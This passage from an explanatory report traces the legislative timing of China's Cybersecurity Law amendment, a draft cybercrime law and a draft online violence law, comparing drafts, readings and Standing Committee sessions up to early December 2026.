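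Changes in the last days before a vote tend to be smaller, but they do happen. For the Cybersecurity Law amendment, NPC Observer lists a report on the results of deliberation dated 24 October 2025 and another on suggested revisions dated 27 October. The Standing Committee passed the amendment the next day. The vote itself rarely matters much, so anyone who wants the text changed has to persuade the drafters well before it. The original Cybersecurity Law passed in 2016 with 154 votes in favor, none against and one abstention.

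The president usually signs the publishing order on the day a law passes, but the wait before the law takes effect varies. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect about two months after it passed, while the original law took almost seven months, from 7 November 2016 to 1 June 2017. Platforms that had to build warning systems and evidence tools would probably ask for a longer wait, although the 2024 Provisions already require many of these tools.

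### How long two related laws have taken

The Cybersecurity Law amendment and the cybercrime law suggest how much the timing can vary. The dates for the cybercrime law's inclusion in earlier plans come from NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

| Stage | Cybersecurity Law amendment | Cybercrime law | Online violence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on annual plans | On the 2024 and 2025 plans | Backup project every year from 2021 to 2025; not named in 2026 | Preparatory subject in 2026 |
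| First public draft | 12 September 2022 | January 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Next public draft before submission | 28 March 2025 | None known | None known |
| First reading | 8–12 September 2025 | Not on the August or November 2026 agenda | Not on the August or November 2026 agenda |
| Passed | 28 October 2025, at the second reading | Not passed | Not passed |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Not in force | Not in force |

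The Standing Committee adopted the amendment just over three years after the first public draft. Two and a half of those years passed between the two public drafts, and only the last seven weeks came after the first reading began. The CAC's first consultation was therefore a poor guide to when the law would change.

If the online violence law took as long to pass after its first public draft as the amendment did, it would pass in September 2029. If the CAC needed no further consultation and the bill moved as fast as the amendment did after its second consultation closed, it would pass around the end of February 2027. These dates show how wide the range is and are not forecasts. The February 2027 date may be too early, because the amendment changed parts of an existing law, while the 2026 draft is a new law with 60 articles.

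The cybercrime law was a backup project for five years before its first public text, a draft, appeared in January 2026. The Ministry of Public Security has been drafting it, and the State Council is due to submit it. The Standing Committee's five-year plan puts it in Category II, for laws to be submitted when conditions are ready, whereas the Cybersecurity Law amendment was in Category I, for bills expected within the term. Although the draft has been published, the law is not among those named in the 2026 plan.

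The online violence law moved faster at the start. The CAC published a full draft 11 weeks after the 2026 plan was released, so it had probably done much of the drafting before the plan came out, and it could build on the 2024 Provisions. This shows that the CAC is eager to have the law, but the Standing Committee still decides when to review it.

### The position in early December 2026

The consultation closed on 28 August, and no later step is known. There are no known reports of State Council approval, submission to the Standing Committee, a revised version or a further consultation.

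The Standing Committee held its 24th session from 25 to 28 August and its 25th from 2 to 6 November. The August session ended on the last day for comments, so the draft's absence from that agenda was unsurprising. Its absence from the November agenda, which included new bills on criminal procedure, renewable energy and tax collection, is more informative.

The Standing Committee also met in late December in 2024 and 2025, so it may meet again in December 2026. No agenda for such a session was known by 5 December, but a first reading before the end of the year is still possible, since the Council of Chairpersons announced the August session only a week before it opened and the November session 11 days before. Adoption in 2026 is very unlikely because the Standing Committee would have to pass a new 60-article law at its first reading.
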